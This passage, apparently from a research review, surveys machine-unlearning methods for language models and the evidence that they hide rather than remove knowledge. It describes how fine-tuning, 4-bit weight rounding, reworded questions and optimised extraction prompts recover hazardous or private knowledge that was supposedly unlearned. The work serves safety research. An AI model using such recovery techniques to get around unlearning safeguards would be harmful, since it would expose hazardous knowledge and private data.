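| MMLU | 58.1% | 44.7% | 51.2% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 5.48 | 7.10 |

LLMU lowered the model's general knowledge score by three times as many points as its hazardous biology score. The model's chat score fell to the lowest possible value. SCRUB and SSD, which other researchers had developed for image classifiers, also did badly.

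RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is Li and colleagues' own method. It works on activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. On hazardous text, RMU pushes the activations at one layer towards a fixed random vector, which makes them hard for later layers to use. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, it keeps the activations close to their original values. The forgetting loss is the squared distance between the activations and the random vector. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU therefore has a target, and the push shrinks as the activations approach that target.

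An earlier version of the paper used a method called CUT, which relied on keywords such as "malware analysis" instead of the random vector that RMU uses. CUT's results were similar, with 29.3% on hazardous biology, 57.0% on MMLU and 7.20 on MT-Bench. Neither method was precise. CUT lowered the model's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, and RMU also lowered that score sharply.

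A reasonable defence of LLMU is that Yao and colleagues designed it mainly for harmful questions paired with harmful answers, whereas Li and colleagues gave it research papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. They cut each sample to 200 characters. A fragment that short may contain nothing dangerous, and gradient ascent on it would mostly penalise scientific English. The documents also are not divided into prompt and answer, so LLMU could not spare the prompt's ordinary words, a step Yao and colleagues had found important.

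Li and colleagues did tune the method, searching over four learning rates, three training lengths and three weights for the forgetting loss. They replaced the limit on the forgetting loss with a fixed number of steps, but this probably mattered little because the limit in ByteDance's script never took effect.

Yao and colleagues also used LLMU to unlearn passages of *Harry Potter*, but they tested only whether the model would continue the text. Li and colleagues tested whether a model could still answer questions about the subject in a different format. Li and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence about how well LLMU stops harmful replies, but strong evidence against using it to remove a body of knowledge.

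### Later repairs

*Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses selective knowledge negation to avoid gradient ascent on the original model. It first trains a model to absorb harmful knowledge, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original weights. The paper reports a harmless model with satisfactory utility. In principle, the approach has an advantage because learning harmful text is ordinary training, which converges on its own, and the subtraction happens only once. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the approach to a continuing series of removal requests.

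Pang and colleagues kept gradient ascent but added training on several harmless texts for each unwanted one. This resembles random mismatch, except that they mostly chose the harmless texts for their similarity to the unwanted text. On TOFU, their method raised OPT-2.7B's forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 with little change in utility.

A model can evidently still collapse when the push away from the unwanted data fades during training. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, the original Llama 2 7B scored 55.2 on knowledge it was supposed to keep. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0, and Pang and colleagues' method reduced it to 1.9. They count 1.9 as a success because the benchmark's criterion only requires a score above zero, but the model had lost nearly all of that knowledge. NPO alone also scored 0. Adding a loss on the articles to be kept raised its score to 40.5, but the model then retained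 most of what it was meant to forget.

Gradient ascent remains a standard baseline, though papers credit it to different authors. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) cites Yao and colleagues, while *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) cites Jang and colleagues. *BLADE* draws on OpenUnlearning, a public toolkit that includes gradient ascent.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues object that NPO's push fades but never reaches zero. Their forgetting loss makes the model less certain about each token of the unwanted text, and once the uncertainty reaches a set level, the gradient for that token is zero. Before every forgetting step, the method takes several ordinary training steps on the data to be kept, which repairs damage before it builds up. On the *Harry Potter* books, it scored 0.818 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, compared with 0.753 for the best rival. A different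 method scored highest on the BBC articles, but *BLADE* stayed stable through four successive rounds of unlearning on them, while its strongest competitor collapsed.

*BLADE* aims to make the model highly uncertain about the unwanted text, and a model that is uncertain enough about every next word will write nonsense. *BLADE*'s target is therefore closer to Yao and colleagues' standard than to the classical one, even though it replaces their forgetting loss.

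## Whether the knowledge is removed or only hidden

A model that keeps its other abilities after unlearning may still hold the knowledge it was meant to forget. Critics of gradient ascent argue that it suppresses this knowledge rather than removing it. They say the model learns to recognise certain prompts and fail on them, while the knowledge stays in its weights.

The method's losses give critics a strong argument that the knowledge is only hidden. The forget loss falls just as far whether the model loses the underlying facts or learns to spot a harmful question and write blanks. The normal loss penalises changes to the model's other answers, and many of those harmless answers depend on the same chemistry as the harmful ones. The easiest way to lower both losses is probably to detect harmful prompts and leave the facts intact. Yao and colleagues explained their own results on false answers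 in much the same way. Their tests couldn't show which had happened, because a blank reply looks the same whether the model has lost the facts or merely stopped writing them.

If the critics are right, the knowledge should return after a change that could not have taught it again.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave removal an exact definition. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Now imagine that the other year had been the true one and the model had learned that instead. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights would have come out the same either way, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols:

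I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, and U is the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that never outputs the year still fails this test if its weights contain any information about it.

Nobody can calculate how much knowledge remains in a real language model after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimated it indirectly. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the date of one event shouldn't reveal the date of another, so if accuracy rises on the facts left out of the retraining, the model must have kept them.

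Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three kinds of knowledge from its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. They tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, limiting the loss of accuracy on other material to 5%. They then retrained the models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on the rest. Every unlearned model scored at least 88% as high on these held-out facts as the original model did after the same retraining. Retraining often restored accuracy even when the unlearning had used no retain loss.

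The figure of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 62%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model would still have about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Gradient ascent did much better on invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning, with a recovery rate below 35%, while RMU's stayed high. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Yao and colleagues' copyright test may have been easy for the same reason, since they fine-tuned their models on *Harry Potter* shortly before making them unlearn it.

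A low recovery rate does not prove that the knowledge was removed. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts might then fail to recover the others.

### LLMU after further training

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used LLMU to make two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B, unlearn either general biology, using Wikipedia articles, or the hazardous subjects in WMDP. They then trained the models further on ordinary web text. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and perplexity on web text before and after unlearning.

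| Model and subject | Original | After LLMU | After further training | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, biology | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% | 7.9 → 2.1 billion |
| Llama 3, biology | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% | 13.6 → 2,870 |
| Zephyr, hazardous biology | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% | 7.9 → 30,300 |
| Llama 3, hazardous biology | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% | 13.6 → 25.7 |

Web text contains some biology, but brief training on it would hardly teach a model exactly as much as it had known before, all four times. It is far more likely that the knowledge was never removed.

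The perplexity figures suggest another explanation, that LLMU may simply have broken Zephyr and further training repaired it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a rise from 7.9 to 2.1 billion means that the average loss went from about 2 to about 21. This explanation fits the last row less well, because Llama 3's perplexity only about doubled there, yet its accuracy fell to 3% and then recovered completely.

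Doshi and Stickland left out the random mismatch loss because their data did not consist of questions and answers. They acknowledge that including it might have improved the results, although their limitations section labels it with the symbol for a different loss. Their findings therefore apply to LLMU as later researchers usually run it, and less certainly to Yao and colleagues' full method.

They also tried to recover the knowledge without changing the weights, by rewording questions or altering the text before them. Their most dramatic figure, a 1,750% increase, is weak evidence because accuracy rose only from 1% to 18%, and guessing would give 25%. Scores can fall below chance because the model often gives no answer. Stronger evidence is that the unlearned Zephyr was right 47% of the time when it did answer a biology question. Llama 3's biology score also rose from 11.7% to 39.6%, well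 above chance.

### Knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

Developers often quantize a model, rounding its weights to a small set of values to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning without further training. They made a model unlearn the *Harry Potter* novels and scored how closely it could continue the text, with 100 as a perfect match.

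| Model | Unrounded | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL divergence | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + KL divergence | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

Gradient ascent with a KL divergence penalty cut the model's score to 13% of the original's. A model retrained without the novels scored slightly higher, so the 13% was not leftover memory, and by the usual test the unlearning had fully succeeded. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reversed nearly all of it, raising the score to 89% of what the original model scored with the same rounding. Rounding did not restore the score after gradient ascent alone, but only because that method had destroyed the model.

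The explanation Zhang and colleagues propose is that protecting utility keeps the weight changes small. Rounding to N bits moves each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

In their illustration, the largest weight is 200, which makes the rounding step 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning shifts every weight by 1, about one weight in 25 crosses a rounding boundary at 4 bits, and the rest round to the same values as the original model's weights. At 8 bits, nearly two-thirds cross a boundary, so most of the unlearning survives. Researchers typically unlearn with learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with 3×10⁻⁴ in the original training of Llama 3 8B.

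Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by making larger changes to the model. They raised the learning rate and changed only the parts most involved in the unwanted text. Rounding then no longer restored the model's knowledge of the novels, but the results depended heavily on the settings, and one version's truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

### Why unlearning stays shallow

In *SoK*, a review of 187 works, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call unlearning shallow when it succeeds only for the model's exact current weights and nearby weights still yield the knowledge. In their example, an image classifier that had unlearned a class through gradient ascent relearned it in a markedly different way from a classifier retrained without that class.

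In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge that survives unlearning inside a language model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on emails from the energy company Enron, then applied 19 unlearning methods to personal details such as email addresses. After gradient ascent, the model revealed 0.49% of the details when prompted directly, but 54% after a little fine-tuning. The original model reached 61% after fine-tuning, and one trained without the emails reached 13%. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the gradient ascent model for longer than the other two, but that seems unlikely to account for the 41-point gap between it and the model trained without the emails.

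They then compared each layer's activations before and after unlearning. Methods that work on the model's output, including gradient ascent and NPO, changed the activations little except near the last layers. NPO left them almost identical until layer 24 of 28. The critics would expect roughly this pattern if the model still retrieves a fact and blocks it just before producing its output.

Chen and colleagues also found that gradient ascent suppressed details about people outside the forget set as thoroughly as details about those in it. Yao and colleagues wanted this kind of generalisation, but every question followed the same template, so a model that had learned to fail on the template would show the same pattern. Fine-tuning recovered 54% when the forget set covered a fifth of the private details and 31% when it covered half, so gradient ascent may remove some knowledge if it has enough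 examples.

A more mathematical explanation comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. A model's activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share. Xiao and colleagues found that gradient ascent mainly changes the activations along these directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derived the share that retraining recovers along a given direction:

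recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

σ² is the variance along the direction, T the amount of retraining and c a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining recovers 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it recovers 3%.

Xiao and colleagues' method therefore ignores the dominant directions and pushes only along the minor ones. It modifies losses that act on activations, such as RMU's, so it would replace gradient ascent rather than repair it. In Deeb and Roger's test, the original model scored 57.6% on hazardous cybersecurity questions. RMU cut this to 28.7%, but retraining raised it back to 54.6%. The best combination that included the new method scored 25.9% before retraining and 31.6% after, with little loss of general knowledge. Much of this improvement came from an earlier technique that filters the gradients in a similar way. When the new method was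 the only addition to RMU, it lowered the score after retraining by less than one point. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the combination survives quantization or hostile prompting.

Resistance to recovery can also be a sign of wider damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extended WMDP with prompts meant to extract the knowledge and with safe questions on neighbouring subjects. On Llama 3 8B, a simplified form of NPO cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 69.1% to 26.1%, close to guessing, but the most effective extraction method raised it to 60.1%. With RMU, accuracy stayed at 28.1% despite the extraction attempts. But the RMU model answered only 26% of the safe biology questions correctly, while the original model answered all of them. On Zephyr, RMU lowered the overall MMLU score by about one point and the score on safe neighbouring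 questions from 98% to 47%, so a general test can miss most of the damage. The study did not test plain gradient ascent. GPT-5.2 wrote the safe questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones.

### Objections to the tests

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many such tests can't distinguish knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge that the test supplies. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. The model had no information about those other authors, so the questions must contain patterns that reveal answers.

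They make a similar argument about prompts that software has optimised to extract knowledge. One such prompt could hold about 1,500 bits of information, and they estimate that the correct answers it produced required about 1,430 bits. But capacity alone doesn't show that the prompt contained the answers, especially since its makers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions and tested it on more than a thousand.

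Feng and colleagues also show that results depend on the scoring method. After retraining, unlearned models recovered their accuracy on hazardous biology questions when the researchers took the most probable letter, A to D, as the answer. The recovery was much weaker, particularly for NPO, when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead. Multiple-choice scores are therefore an unreliable guide to what a model will write.

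These objections weaken some of the evidence much more than the rest. Deeb and Roger chose independent facts so that retraining would not teach the answers, and when they retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, it reached only 31.2%, not far above guessing. Their tests used multiple-choice questions, so they are weaker evidence of what the models would write unprompted. But a model that can pick the right letter has information about the answer in its weights, so by Deeb and Roger's definition the information has not been removed. Neither objection applies to the quantization result, because rounding adds no information and the researchers scored freely written text. Feng and colleagues tested RMU and NPO, not gradient ascent, and they do not claim that either method removes knowledge.

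### When suppression is enough

Yao and colleagues' standard covers only what a model writes. That could be enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers and lets people send only prompts. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that whether suppression is enough depends on the threat. They judge it sufficient to stop a model reciting copyrighted text under standard conditions. For private data, they say the model's internal representations must change, and for hazardous knowledge they require true forgetting, which none of the methods they review achieves. They also consider unlearning poorly suited to false statements, Yao and colleagues' third application, because there is usually no particular training example to remove.

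Hidden knowledge can return even when a company keeps the model's weights private. Chen and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. The company may also undo the unlearning by rounding the weights or training further on harmless text. To prevent this, it would have to unlearn last and test the exact version it releases. Even then, Doshi and Stickland's results show that users can recover some knowledge just by rewording their questions.

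Yao, Xu and Liu have since endorsed a stricter standard in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), which they wrote with eleven other researchers. Its first author is Sijia Liu, not the Yang Liu of the original paper. It defines unlearning as eliminating the influence of the unwanted data and removing the related capabilities. Sijia Liu and colleagues want researchers to test unlearned models with paraphrases, other languages, hostile prompts and further training, and they cite the quantization result as a weakness. They call for "deep" modifications to the model and doubt that methods which only alter its input produce genuine unlearning. The original paper's experiments could not show success by this standard, because they used direct prompts on unlearned models that had not been modified further. The newer paper keeps the original argument that bad examples are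 cheaper to collect than good ones.

### Leaving the data out

A developer can avoid the question of removal by filtering the unwanted material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Deeb and Roger dismissed filtering in 2024 as impractical because the datasets are so large, and Diamant and colleagues still maintain in 2026 that nobody can screen them thoroughly. The cost of retraining is a strong objection to filtering for a model that already exists, but a weaker one for the next model, which has to be trained anyway.

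The retrained models in these studies suggest what filtering could achieve. The model fine-tuned without the *Harry Potter* novels was no better at continuing them after rounding than before, and the one trained without the Enron emails leaked far fewer personal details after fine-tuning than the unlearned model did. But in both experiments the researchers knew exactly which texts to leave out, and a developer who wants to filter out harmful text has no such list.
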